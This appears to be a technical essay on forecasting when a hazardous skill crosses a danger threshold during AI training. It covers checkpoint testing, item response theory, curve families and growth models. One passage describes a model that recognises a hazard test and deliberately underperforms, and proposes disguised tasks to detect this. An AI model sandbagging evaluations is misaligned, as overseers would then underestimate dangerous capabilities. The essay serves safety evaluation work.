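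The correction is a short finishing run. The developer copies the checkpoint, trains the copy a little further while lowering the learning rate, tests it and discards it, while the main run continues. *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (2025) describes finishing runs of 2.1 to 75 billion tokens, and *WSM* (2025) used 100 billion from a checkpoint at 7 trillion. Three finishing runs of 100 billion tokens would add 2.5% to the invented run's planned 12 trillion. But in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), from a European open-model project, the learning rate falls over the last fifth of every run. Under that rule, finishing runs ending at 1, 2 and 4 trillion tokens would take 1.4 trillion, or nearly 12% of the planned total. Every finishing run should also use the same kind of data. If only some use specially selected text,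 the differences between their scores will partly reflect what the models learned from it.

Merging can stand in for a finishing run, because averaging the weights cancels much of the overshooting. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) trained one copy of a model for 250 billion more tokens at a constant learning rate and another with a falling rate. Merged checkpoints from the constant-rate copy did better than the falling-rate copy early on and about as well later. Nvidia's team used merging in this way for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). As the learning rate fell during the last 5 trillion of the model's 25 trillion tokens, the gap between merged and ordinary checkpoints largely closed. The ordinary checkpoints' scores therefore rose partly because the model was learning and partly because this gap was closing.

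The effect on the slope is simple to write down. If *s*(*t*) is the shortfall in log-odds after *t* trillion tokens, then

measured log-odds = achievable log-odds − *s*(*t*)

and the measured slope is too low by the rate at which *s* grows. With a constant shortfall of 0.5, the slope is right and only the level is wrong: the third checkpoint could reach about 35%, not 25%. Now suppose that the shortfall grows from 0.3 at 1 trillion tokens to 0.9 at 4 trillion. The achievable scores are then 13% and 45%, and the model is nearly at the threshold. If the shortfall instead shrinks from 0.9 to 0.3, they are 21% and 31%, and less than half of the measured growth is real. The same three measured scores fit all of these histories.

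Evidence on whether the shortfall stays constant is mixed, and nearly all of it concerns the loss. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studies models that generate text by gradually restoring a corrupted passage, and finds that lowering the learning rate improved the loss by a steady 2.45 ± 0.14%. The OpenEuroLLM team found that the gain varied, and was larger with higher learning rates, smaller batches and bigger models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that a higher learning rate made pretraining worse and the final stage better by exactly the same amount.

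These results partly agree, because a single run often keeps its model size, batch size and learning rate fixed for long stretches, during which its shortfall in loss may be fairly steady. But a shortfall measured on a small model probably won't apply to a large one, and a steady shortfall in loss doesn't necessarily mean a steady shortfall in a hazard score, as the uneven gains of the Japanese model suggest.

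The checkpoint has also had no RL or other training after pretraining, so it may have useful knowledge but fail to follow the instructions or keep working through a long task. Wang and colleagues found that models' ranking before such training often poorly predicted their ranking after it. The usual correction is to fine-tune a copy of every checkpoint on the same small set of examples, which teach the form of the task but not the hazardous skill. This fine-tuning can't reproduce everything a long RL stage would add.

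Fine-tuning can add both systematic and random error to the scores. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) shows that models forget more during fine-tuning the longer they have been pretrained. The same fine-tuning recipe could therefore lower the scores of late checkpoints more than early ones, making growth look slower than it is. Scores also vary randomly between fine-tuning runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), scores from runs that differed only in their seed varied about twice as much as the usual sampling error. Fine-tuning each checkpoint from several seeds reduces this random error but not the error from forgetting.

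Weak elicitation is the remaining cause. A model that fails with a plain prompt may succeed with a code editor, more time and a few retries. The developer should fix an elicitation budget before the run, covering the tools, number of attempts, computing power and engineer hours allowed for each checkpoint. A fixed budget is fairer than a fixed prompt, because a prompt tuned to one checkpoint may suit another badly. The engineers should do the tuning on practice tasks outside the 200. If a much better tool appears during the run, the developer can retest the earlier checkpoints with it.

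### Keeping the test's meaning constant

Even if every checkpoint is perfectly finished and elicited, the slope across them is misleading if the meaning of a test score changes during training. Measurement invariance rules this out. It requires that checkpoints with the same underlying skill, θ, have the same chance of solving each task.

Contamination breaks the condition when solutions to test tasks appear in the training text. If the solutions to ten of the 200 tasks appear between 2 and 4 trillion tokens, they can raise the score by as much as 5 points, more than half of the 9-point rise. The leak raises scores only from then on, so it changes the slope as well as the level. The developer can search the training text for the tasks and keep some tasks private to see whether scores on them rise at the same rate.

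The answer format can matter just as much. Madaan and colleagues tested their models on MMLU, a set of 14,042 exam questions with four options each, in two formats. In the standard format, the model picks the letter A, B, C or D. In the other, the model never sees the list of options, and its answer is the option whose text it rates as the most probable continuation. After 210 billion tokens, the 7-billion-weight models scored 26% with letters, barely better than guessing, and 37% with the full text. A 13-billion-weight model's score with letters jumped at around 800 billion tokens and then overtook its score with the full text. The jump largely reflects the model learning to use the letters, because its full-text scores had already shown its knowledge of the subjects growing steadily.

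Neither format works for the whole run, because the letter format understates what early checkpoints know and the text format understates large finished models. One finished model with 70 billion weights scored 79% with letters and 61% without. A developer who switches formats should test the same checkpoints in both for a while, or the switch will look like a change in skill.

A model may also learn to recognise that it is taking a hazard test. If it then refuses or deliberately does badly, its score can fall while its skill grows. The developer can check for this by rewriting some tasks to look like ordinary work and comparing the results.

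### Item response theory and linked tasks

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, estimates how hard each task is along with how skilled each test-taker is. In its common two-parameter form, the chance of solving task *j* is

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−*aⱼ*(θ − *bⱼ*)))

Here *bⱼ* is the task's difficulty, the skill at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of success. The discrimination, *aⱼ*, is how sharply that chance rises with skill around that point. With *a* = 1, a checkpoint with skill −1 has a 73% chance of success on a task of difficulty −2 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 0. For multiple-choice questions, the curve needs a floor at the guessing rate, which *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* fixes at 0.25 for four options.

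Because skill and difficulty share a scale, checkpoints can take different tests and still be compared, provided that some tasks appear in both tests. Suppose an early checkpoint scores 60% on an easy test and a later one scores 55% on a harder test. The raw score falls, but the success rate on the shared tasks rises from 30% to 50%. If those tasks have similar difficulties and *a* = 1, skill grew by about 0.85 in log-odds, and the second test must be about 1.05 harder than the first. *On Longitudinal Item Response Theory Models* (Wang and Nydick, 2019) shows how to fit such a scale and a growth curve together, and cites a recommendation that at least 20% of a test's tasks be shared.

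For 200 tasks, that means 40. With so few, the estimated growth of 0.85 has a standard error of nearly 0.5. Schools have to accept this kind of error, but a developer can link the whole test by running every saved checkpoint on every new task.

The link works only if the shared tasks keep their difficulty. If one task suddenly becomes easier relative to the others, perhaps because its solution leaked, the developer can spot it and drop it. But if every task becomes harder at once because the model has started to recognise the test, the statistics can't distinguish this from a loss of skill, so the developer still needs checks such as disguised tasks.

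Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied item response theory to pretraining checkpoints in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They used the results of 102 other models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination (*a*) of questions in six benchmarks. They then tested six models at 61 to 94 checkpoints each, choosing each next question to give the most information at the model's estimated skill. A question's information is *a*²*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a correct answer. For a given *a*, this is highest when the model has an even chance of answering correctly.

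With 50 questions per benchmark, this method cut the fluctuation between checkpoints to about a third of its level with random questions. Fluctuation here is the total up-and-down movement relative to the overall gain. The improvement came mainly from choosing the questions. With 500 random questions, scores from item response theory fluctuated slightly more than plain accuracy. That fits the earlier finding of Madaan and colleagues, who warned against using such methods to reduce noise but had not tried adapting the questions to the model. The new scale also showed growth that didn't show up in accuracy. Over the last 30% of one run, accuracy on a common-sense test was flat while estimated skill kept rising.

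Questions that none of the 102 models could answer all received the same maximum difficulty, because the data could not separate them. This is a serious limitation for measuring dangerous capabilities, since the hazardous tasks that matter most are likely to be ones that few or no models have solved.

### Tests stuck at zero or at 100%

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported results from its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that a model must break into and take over. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, but its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every completed attempt, though it faced no active defenders and a setup error gave it some extra starting access. These are two released models rather than checkpoints from one training run, but testing checkpoints this way would produce the same kind of record, with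 no successes at first and then success in every completed attempt.

Scores of zero carry almost no information about growth. No successes on 200 tasks shows only that the success rate is probably below 1.5%, a log-odds of about −4.2. The true log-odds could stay at −10 for the whole run or climb from −10 to −6, and the score would most likely be zero at every checkpoint in either case. Under the information formula, a task with a 0.1% chance of success carries about 1/250 of the information of an equally discriminating task with an even chance, so a few dozen well-chosen tasks provide more information than thousands that the model has almost no chance of solving.

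Scores near 100% can also hide differences between models. The security firm Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results for the same two models on shorter tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. OpenAI also reports 100% for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, another hacking test. Because the older model was at the floor of one test and close to the ceiling of others, none of them shows how far apart the two models are. On evading detection, the models scored 51% and 52%. This result is more useful because the test had room to show a large gain and did not show one.

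The problem is worst when the test is as demanding as the threshold. One form of OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold is the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. If a test counts only that achievement, the model's score stays at zero until about when it reaches the threshold, which is too late for a warning.

Giving partial credit for unfinished attempts makes it easier to measure progress between checkpoints. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a news report on an easier range from the same institute, one checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the full 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer one in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, chance could easily explain the difference. Counting the steps completed in each attempt would also use information from failed attempts,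 register progress even in a model that never finishes, and avoid some of the jumps that all-or-nothing scoring creates.

However, a model stuck at step 5 never gets to try step 6, so the 32 steps are not independent tasks. The developer can fix this by also starting the model partway through, with the earlier steps already done. Each step then becomes a separate task that is easier than the whole attack, so the developer can see growth well before the model can complete the attack. These tasks help only if they draw on the same skill as the full attack. If a model masters the common opening steps but makes no progress on the rare, difficult one, a rising average is of little use for predicting when the full attack will work.

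To reach the 50% threshold on the invented run's 200-task test, the model has to solve at least 50 tasks that the third checkpoint failed, and perhaps no checkpoint has ever solved them. The run's own scores can't show whether those tasks are slightly too hard or far out of reach, even though the test looks well placed, with its threshold in the middle of the range. If the developer already has a stronger finished model, it can estimate the tasks' difficulties in advance by running that model and its checkpoints on them. For tasks that no existing model can solve, the developer can only estimate difficulty from human judgement or easier versions of the same task.

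## Choosing the time axis and the shape of the curve

Once the developer has usable scores, they have to choose what to plot them against and what kind of curve to fit. Almost any sensible combination fits the data well, but the threshold lies outside the range of the data, where the resulting curves differ greatly.

### Four crossing times from the same scores

The invented run scored 10%, 16% and 25% after 1, 2 and 4 trillion tokens. The developer could draw a straight line through the percentages or through their log-odds, and could measure training in tokens or in the logarithm of tokens. On a logarithmic axis, the distance from 4 to 8 trillion tokens is the same as the distance from 1 to 2 trillion, because both are doublings.

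Scores of 10%, 16% and 25% at 1, 2 and 4 trillion tokens have log-odds of −2.20, −1.66 and −1.10, a rise of about 0.55 per doubling of tokens. The 50% threshold is 0 in log-odds, so at that rate the score reaches it after two more doublings, at 16 trillion tokens. If the log-odds are instead fitted with a straight line against the token count, the line starts at −2.48, rises 0.354 per trillion tokens and reaches 0 at 7.0 trillion. A straight line fitted to the percentages rises 7.5 points per doubling and reaches 50% only at 42 trillion.

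| Straight line through | Crossing time | Forecast at 8 trillion | Forecast at 12 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds against tokens | 7.0 trillion | 59% | 85% |
| Percentage against tokens | 9.0 trillion | 45% | 65% |
| Log-odds against log tokens | 16 trillion | 37% | 44% |
| Percentage against log tokens | 42 trillion | 32% | 36% |

(The line in the opening example, which crossed at 9.6 trillion, used only the last two scores.)

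If log-odds grow steadily with tokens, the skill crosses its threshold before the next test at 8 trillion tokens, and the developer needs safeguards almost at once. If either scale grows steadily with log tokens, the run ends at 12 trillion without a crossing. We can't tell from the scores which of the four lines is right, because every line fits every score to within 1.4 points and the scores have sampling errors of 2 to 3 points. Giving the more precise scores more weight moves the earliest crossing only from 7.0 to 7.2 trillion.

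An extra test at 6 trillion would help more. The four lines, in the order of the table, predict scores of 41%, 35%, 31% and 29% there, and a 200-task test has an error of about 3.4 points. A score of 41% would be strong evidence against both logarithmic lines. A score of 30% would rule out the earliest crossing, but the developer still couldn't tell whether the crossing comes at 16 or 42 trillion. That matters little for a run that stops at 12 trillion.

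### Steps, tokens and compute

The developer could also count training steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of text, so steps and tokens are interchangeable as long as the batch size stays fixed. But suppose each batch holds 4 million tokens up to the 2-trillion mark and 8 million after it. The three checkpoints then fall at steps 250,000, 500,000 and 750,000. A line through log-odds against steps crosses at 8.0 trillion tokens, a trillion later than the line against tokens, only because the batch size changed.

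Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training uses. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is

compute ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Within a single run the number of weights is constant, so compute is proportional to tokens and the crossing time is the same on either axis. The choice matters when the cases are smaller models. A model with 1 billion weights uses as much compute on 4 trillion tokens as a model with 32 billion weights uses on 125 billion tokens, but it is far from obvious that the two have reached the same point in their development.

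Tokens are the simplest time axis for pretraining, but they work badly once RL begins, because the sum of pretraining tokens and tokens from the model's own attempts has no clear meaning. Compute can be added up across stages, but the same amount may raise a hacking score much more in RL than in pretraining, so a single smooth curve over total compute would still describe the score poorly. A separate axis for RL, in steps or compute and starting from zero, is safer.

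### Loss as a clock

The developer can also measure progress by loss, which reflects how well a checkpoint predicts text, and treat checkpoints with the same loss as equally far along. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites several studies in which models of different sizes did about equally well on tasks once they had reached the same loss. If that held for hazardous skills, small and large models would follow about the same curve, and the developer could use smaller models' runs much more directly. Plotting scores against loss might also account for part of the jump in scores when the learning rate falls near the end of pretraining, since the loss drops at the same time.

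However, a forecast in terms of loss does not give a date. Suppose the invented run had losses of 2.00, 1.90 and 1.82 at its three checkpoints. A straight line through log-odds against loss reaches 50% at a loss of about 1.63, and the developer must then forecast when the loss will fall that far. The improvement shrank from 0.10 in one doubling to 0.08 in the next. If it keeps shrinking by a fifth with each doubling, the loss can never go below 1.50, and it reaches 1.63 only after about 59 trillion tokens. A slightly different loss curve would move that point by many trillions of tokens, so uncertainty about the loss curve makes the date uncertain too.

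The answer also depends on which text the developer uses to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues re-examined models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, the two groups of models followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. When they measured it on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed much better at the same loss. On a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the text reversed which group appeared to improve faster. A similar problem can arise within one run when midtraining changes the data. If midtraining adds code, loss measured on code will fall quickly, while a virology skill may hardly change.

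In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a more ambitious use for loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, the exponential of the loss, and use it to inform shared safety standards. Companies would agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements (quoted in Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

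OpenAI also published the losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the same held-out text from its own codebase. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, although they are almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining. The two models would therefore be at almost the same point on a loss axis.

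Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and agreeing that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But pretraining loss does not reflect anything a model gains in RL. Kaplan illustrated this with OpenAI's figures and Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have pretraining losses of about 0.902 to 0.904, but their index scores are 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A cap on loss alone would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

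Epoch AI, the research group that created the index, found that the best score among reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year. If Anthropic's version of the index has a similar scale, the 15.5-point difference between GPT-4o and o1 equals roughly a year of progress at that rate.

These comparisons are between released models, which may differ in more than their RL. Still, they imply that when a run passes from pretraining to RL, the loss barely changes while the skill may climb a long way. The RL checkpoints therefore all sit at about the same point on the loss axis, and a model fitted to pretraining checkpoints would forecast the same hazard score for every one of them. Kaplan concludes more generally that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A low loss can therefore be a reason for concern about a hazardous skill, but once RL has started, a high loss doesn't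 rule that skill out.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with heavier RL, which may be less safe. Larsen and colleagues, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, think the limit would still be useful, but less so than other ways of slowing development. They note that a company could easily manipulate the loss. For example, a highly capable model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, because it gives that text zero probability. A developer forecasting its own run has no motive to cheat, but switching to a new tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) can shift the loss by accident.

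### The main families of curve

The formulas below use *t* for time on the chosen axis, *p* for the success rate and *y* for its log-odds.

| Curve | Formula | What the developer estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *y* = *a* + *bt* | Starting level and slope |
| Free-form | *y* = *a* + *bλₜ* | Starting level, total growth and the share of it reached by each checkpoint |
| Logistic, in log time | *p* = *c*/(1 + (*m*/*t*)^*β*) | Ceiling, midpoint and steepness |
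| Gompertz, in log time | *p* = *c* exp(−*A*/*t*^*β*) | Ceiling, early shortfall and steepness |
| Piecewise | *y* = *a* + *b₁t* + *b₂* max(0, *t* − *k*) | Starting level, first slope, change of slope and, if unknown, the break *k* |

A **straight line** needs the least data and is the natural choice for three checkpoints. A straight line in log-odds is an S-shaped curve in percentages, flattening near 0% and 100%. Its weakness is that it can't level off at any other floor or ceiling.

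The **free-form** curve, which psychologists call a latent basis model, has no assumed shape. The developer sets *λ* to 0 at one checkpoint and 1 at another, and estimates the rest. In the invented run, with *λ* set to 0 at 1 trillion tokens and 1 at 4 trillion, the estimate at 2 trillion is 0.49, because 49% of the growth in log-odds between those two checkpoints had happened by then. Forecasts for 8 or 12 trillion need values of *λ* that the run can't provide, but finished runs of the same recipe can. If *λ* averages 1.6 at 8 trillion in those runs, the forecast log-odds are −2.20 + 1.10 × 1.6 = −0.44, or a probability of 39%. The free-form curve is therefore most useful to a developer that has repeated the recipe at a small scale and trusts that the shape will be the same in the larger run.

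A **logistic** curve can have a ceiling below 100%, which makes sense if some tasks are broken or too hard for the model however long it trains. The midpoint *m* is the time when the score reaches half the ceiling. With a ceiling of 100%, the curve is the same as the straight line through log-odds against log tokens, and the crossing comes at 16 trillion tokens. With a ceiling of 80% it comes at 19 trillion, and with a ceiling of 60% at 34 trillion. All three curves pass within 0.3 points of every score, so three early scores contain almost no information about the ceiling, and the developer has to find it some other way.

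The **Gompertz** curve also has a ceiling but is lopsided. On a log axis, it grows fastest at about 37% of its ceiling, compared with 50% for the logistic, and takes longer to cover the rest. With a ceiling of 100%, it predicts the invented run's crossing at 27 trillion tokens.

These two shapes are hard to tell apart by how well they fit. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed team, compares several curves on a different kind of growth, the progress of AI agents over 12 to 72 hours of work on long tasks. For progress averaged over many tasks, the typical error on a 100-point scale was 0.390 points for a logistic curve in log time, 0.402 for the Gompertz curve and 0.717 for a straight line through the scores. Both S-shapes fit clearly better than the line, but their errors differed by only about a hundredth of a point. In the invented run, choosing one S-shape over the other moves the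 crossing by 11 trillion tokens.

The Seed team also fitted logistic curves to the first 6.5 of 12 hours and predicted the rest with errors below one point. That forecast extends less than one doubling ahead, while the invented run needs one that extends about one and a half. Each score is the best result so far, which removes any declines and much of the noise.

### Breaks between stages

A **piecewise** curve fits a run whose pace of growth changes. The developer usually knows when that could happen, because it chose when to start midtraining, lower the learning rate or begin RL. The developer can fix the break *k* in advance and estimate only the change in slope. If the score may also jump at the break, the formula needs one more term for the size of the jump.

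Suppose that midtraining takes up the last trillion of the invented run's 12 trillion tokens, and that in smaller runs of the same recipe it added 0.4 to the log-odds on top of the earlier trend. The line through log-odds against log tokens reaches 43% at 11 trillion tokens and would cross 50% at 16 trillion. With the midtraining gain added, it crosses 50% at about 11.6 trillion, before the run ends. The developer's best information about the crossing then comes almost entirely from other runs. The developer also has to avoid double counting, because if it gave each checkpoint a short finishing run before testing, the scores already include part of the midtraining gain.

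Breaks at an unknown point are harder to model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post from the AI evaluation group METR, fitted two joined line segments to OpenAI's published losses, plotted by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Someone fitting a line at the end of 2025 would have extended the slow trend. Even a break found afterwards may not be real. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph comes from how OpenAI measured the loss, and OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out data set is small. Mowshowitz doubts this explanation.

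In a growth model, each run can have its own break point, drawn from a distribution that the developer estimates from finished runs. Before the break, the current run's scores show only that it has not happened yet. This rules out the earliest break points in the distribution, but the run's early slope is little help in predicting what comes next.

For the RL stage, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri et al., 2025) fits a sigmoid, or S-shaped, curve to performance against RL compute. The formula resembles the logistic above, with an added term for performance at the start of RL. A whole run could therefore have one S-curve for pretraining and a second that begins with RL. The developer would need separate evidence for the second curve, because pretraining scores alone can't show how much room RL has to improve a skill.

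### Jumps made by scoring and real jumps

A smooth curve would be a poor choice for a skill that appears suddenly. But some skills only seem to appear suddenly because all-or-nothing scoring can turn steady progress into a jump, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023).

If a task needs 20 correct steps in a row and each step succeeds independently with probability *q*, the model completes the task with probability *q*²⁰.

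| Success per step | Failure per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 36% |
| 0.975 | 0.025 | 60% |

The failure rate per step falls steadily, halving with each row. Someone who saw only the whole-task scores would have had almost no basis for a forecast at 1%, and could have missed the score crossing the 50% threshold three rows later. A developer that scores each step can fit the curve to *q* and convert the forecast back into whole-task success.

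Although the scoring rule explains why progress looked abrupt, calling such a jump an artefact can be misleading, because the rise in usable capability is also abrupt. An attacker who needs all 20 steps to succeed gains very little from a model that fails one step in five, but a great deal from a model that fails one in forty.

Other jumps are in the learning. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that a model learns many things suddenly while its overall loss falls smoothly, because sudden drops at different times average out. To find them, they split each change in loss by direction of movement in the space of weights. For one example and one direction, the contribution between two checkpoints is roughly

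change in loss ≈ slope of the loss in that direction × distance moved in it

plus a correction for curvature. They then grouped the examples whose loss changed at the same time in the same direction, on the assumption that those examples depend on the same new skill.

They tried this on a small model that learned to add two three-digit numbers. When they grouped examples by their ordinary loss curves, the groups differed by which digit of the answer the model had to produce. Splitting the loss by direction also revealed a group for carrying a digit, a skill that the ordinary curves had not shown. The method found interpretable groups in a model of English too. This is good evidence that a model can learn a skill suddenly while its overall loss changes smoothly, which is another reason not to time a single skill by the overall loss. It is not evidence that dangerous skills arise this way.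 The method works on saved checkpoints, so it locates a jump after it has happened.

Averaging over many tasks also smooths out real jumps, so a logistic curve may still fit a 200-task score. This assumption is less safe when there are fewer tasks or when they depend more on one missing step. Similarly, single tasks in *EdgeBench* had long plateaus and abrupt breakthroughs, and the logistic fit improved steadily as the team averaged over more of them.

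Skills can also decline, as letter counting did in the larger Olmo 3 model. Logistic and Gompertz curves with positive steepness can only rise, so fitting one would treat a lasting decline as noise and forecast a recovery. A piecewise curve can turn downwards. Crossing a danger threshold still matters if the skill later declines, because the developer has a saved checkpoint with the dangerous skill.

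### How often growth is regular

Fitting any of these curves assumes that capabilities grow in a regular pattern. The best evidence on this comes from studies of downstream scaling, which is how task scores, rather than loss, change as models get larger or train for longer. The results of these studies seem to conflict.

Lourie and colleagues sorted 46 tasks from an earlier study by how scores changed as the loss fell. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. Scores on the rest got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to classify. The trends also depended on details of the set-up. Of ten tasks that also appeared in a second study, three had clearly different trends there. Scores on one common-sense test rose and fell in the first study, which used fewer answer choices, but improved smoothly in the second.

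Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. The Apple team ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion weights and tested them on twelve popular benchmarks. They kept the ratio of tokens to weights at 20 and found that a simple law described the scores:

−ln *p* = *A*/*C*^*α*

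Here *C* is compute, and *A* and *α* differ between benchmarks. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as zero. They fitted the law to smaller runs and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute, with an average error of 2.0 points. A more flexible formula with a smooth break and six parameters had a slightly larger average error of 2.5 points. The simple law's largest error was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems.

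The two results conflict less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues chose well-known benchmarks on which models do improve, and fitted the law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing. That excludes the flat early period, which would make up most of the curve for a hazardous skill that develops late. Lourie and colleagues included many tasks on which their models made little progress, and one of their trendless results arose because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. The 39% is a count for one collection of tasks, not the probability that scores on a given hazard test will grow smoothly, but it does mean that a developer should check for regular growth on its own test before extrapolating, for instance in smaller runs that have already finished.

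The simple law also fits the 20-step example well. When all steps are equally hard and independent, −ln *p* for the whole task is 20 times −ln *q* for a single step. If single steps follow the law, so does the whole task, with the same *α* and an *A* 20 times larger. The rise from 1% to 36% no longer looks like a jump on this scale.

Applying the law within one run needs more care, because each of its points is a finished model of a different size. In a single run the size is fixed and the ratio of tokens to weights keeps growing. A model with 32 billion weights has seen 31 tokens per weight after 1 trillion tokens and 125 after 4 trillion. Krajewski and colleagues give a second formula for varying ratios, with *N* for the number of weights and *D* for the number of tokens:

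−ln *p* = *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

They held out the runs with the most compute and those with the highest ratio, 160, and predicted them with an average error of 1.8 points. *N* does not change within a run, so the first term is constant and the formula is exactly a Gompertz curve in log tokens. The curve's ceiling, exp(−*A*/*N*^*α*), depends on model size.

The developer can use this to estimate the ceiling, which three early scores were not enough to do. They can train smaller models of several sizes, estimate *A* and *α* from them, and calculate the ceiling for the large model. If the constant term is 0.3, the ceiling is 74%, and the invented run crosses the threshold at 41 trillion tokens instead of 27 trillion. If the term is more than 0.69, the score never reaches 50% in pretraining, however long the run continues. The estimate covers only pretraining, and RL could still take the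 skill past the threshold.

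## Fitting a latent growth curve model

A latent growth curve model fits one kind of curve to many cases at once. The simplest version uses a straight line. The example here uses the line through log-odds against log tokens, one of the four that fitted the invented scores about equally well. Each case is one skill with its own 200-task test, and the developer tests every skill at the same checkpoints of one run.

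### The model and its terms

For case *j* at checkpoint *t*, the model is

*yⱼₜ* = *aⱼ* + *bⱼxₜ* + *eⱼₜ*

Here *y* is the log-odds of success and *x* is the number of doublings since 1 trillion tokens, so the checkpoints at 1, 2 and 4 trillion have *x* = 0, 1 and 2. The starting level *a* is the skill's underlying log-odds at *x* = 0, and the slope *b* is its gain per doubling. The residual *e* covers everything the line misses, including chance variation in test scores, fluctuation between checkpoints and any real bend in the curve.

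The meaning of *a* depends on where the developer sets *x* = 0. If that point is at 4 trillion tokens, *a* is the skill's latest level, which is often more useful for a forecast. Moving the zero point changes the variance of *a* and its correlation with the slope, but not the fitted lines.

Fifty separate regressions would also give fifty starting levels and slopes. The growth model adds the assumption that they come from a common distribution, usually a normal one. It estimates the average starting level *μₐ*, the average slope *μ_b*, their variances *σₐ²* and *σ_b²*, and their covariance *σₐ_b*, which is positive if skills that start higher also tend to grow faster. With *σₑ²* for the residual variance, which may differ between checkpoints, these numbers imply what the scores should look like across cases:

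- mean at checkpoint *t* = *μₐ* + *μ_b* *xₜ*
- variance at checkpoint *t* = *σₐ²* + 2*xₜσₐ_b* + *xₜ²σ_b²* + *σₑ²*
- covariance between checkpoints *s* and *t* = *σₐ²* + (*xₛ* + *xₜ*)*σₐ_b* + *xₛxₜσ_b²*

Suppose that skills start at −2.0 on average and gain 0.70 per doubling. Let the variances be 0.25 for starting levels, 0.01 for slopes and 0.03 for residuals, with a covariance of 0.01 between level and slope. The formulas then give these values:

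| | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 4 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −2.0 | −1.3 | −0.6 |
| Variance | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Covariance with the score at 1 trillion | | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Covariance with the score at 2 trillion | | | 0.30 |

Fitting the model means working backwards from the table. The covariance between level and slope is 0.27 − 0.26 = 0.01, and the variance of starting levels is 0.26 − 0.01 = 0.25. The variance of slopes is (0.30 − 0.25 − 3 × 0.01)/2 = 0.01. With real data the numbers never match exactly, so software searches for the values that make the observed scores most probable. The model needs many cases because differences in slope can be estimated only from small differences between covariances.

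Statisticians outside psychology usually write the same model as a mixed-effects regression. They split each slope into the average and a deviation, *bⱼ* = *μ_b* + *vⱼ*, do the same for the starting level with a deviation *uⱼ*, and get

*yⱼₜ* = (*μₐ* + *μ_b* *xₜ*) + (*uⱼ* + *vⱼxₜ*) + *eⱼₜ*

The first bracket holds the "fixed effects", which are the same for every case, and the second holds the "random effects", which vary between cases. The two forms are mathematically equivalent, but the software differs. Mixed-effects programs easily handle cases tested at different times. They also offer restricted maximum likelihood. Ordinary maximum likelihood tends to underestimate the variances when there are fewer than about 50 cases, and the restricted version corrects most of this bias. Latent-curve programs are better for fitting free-form curves and testing overall fit. A developer with 20 or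 30 skills and a simple curve should probably start with the mixed-effects form.

The developer should model the number of tasks solved directly instead of converting it to log-odds first. If the model fails all 200 tasks for a skill, the log-odds are minus infinity, and no line can pass through that point. A binomial growth model treats the count as the number of successes in 200 attempts, each with success probability *p*, and fits the line to the log-odds of *p*. It handles zeros and gives less weight to the less precise early scores.

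### How many checkpoints the model needs

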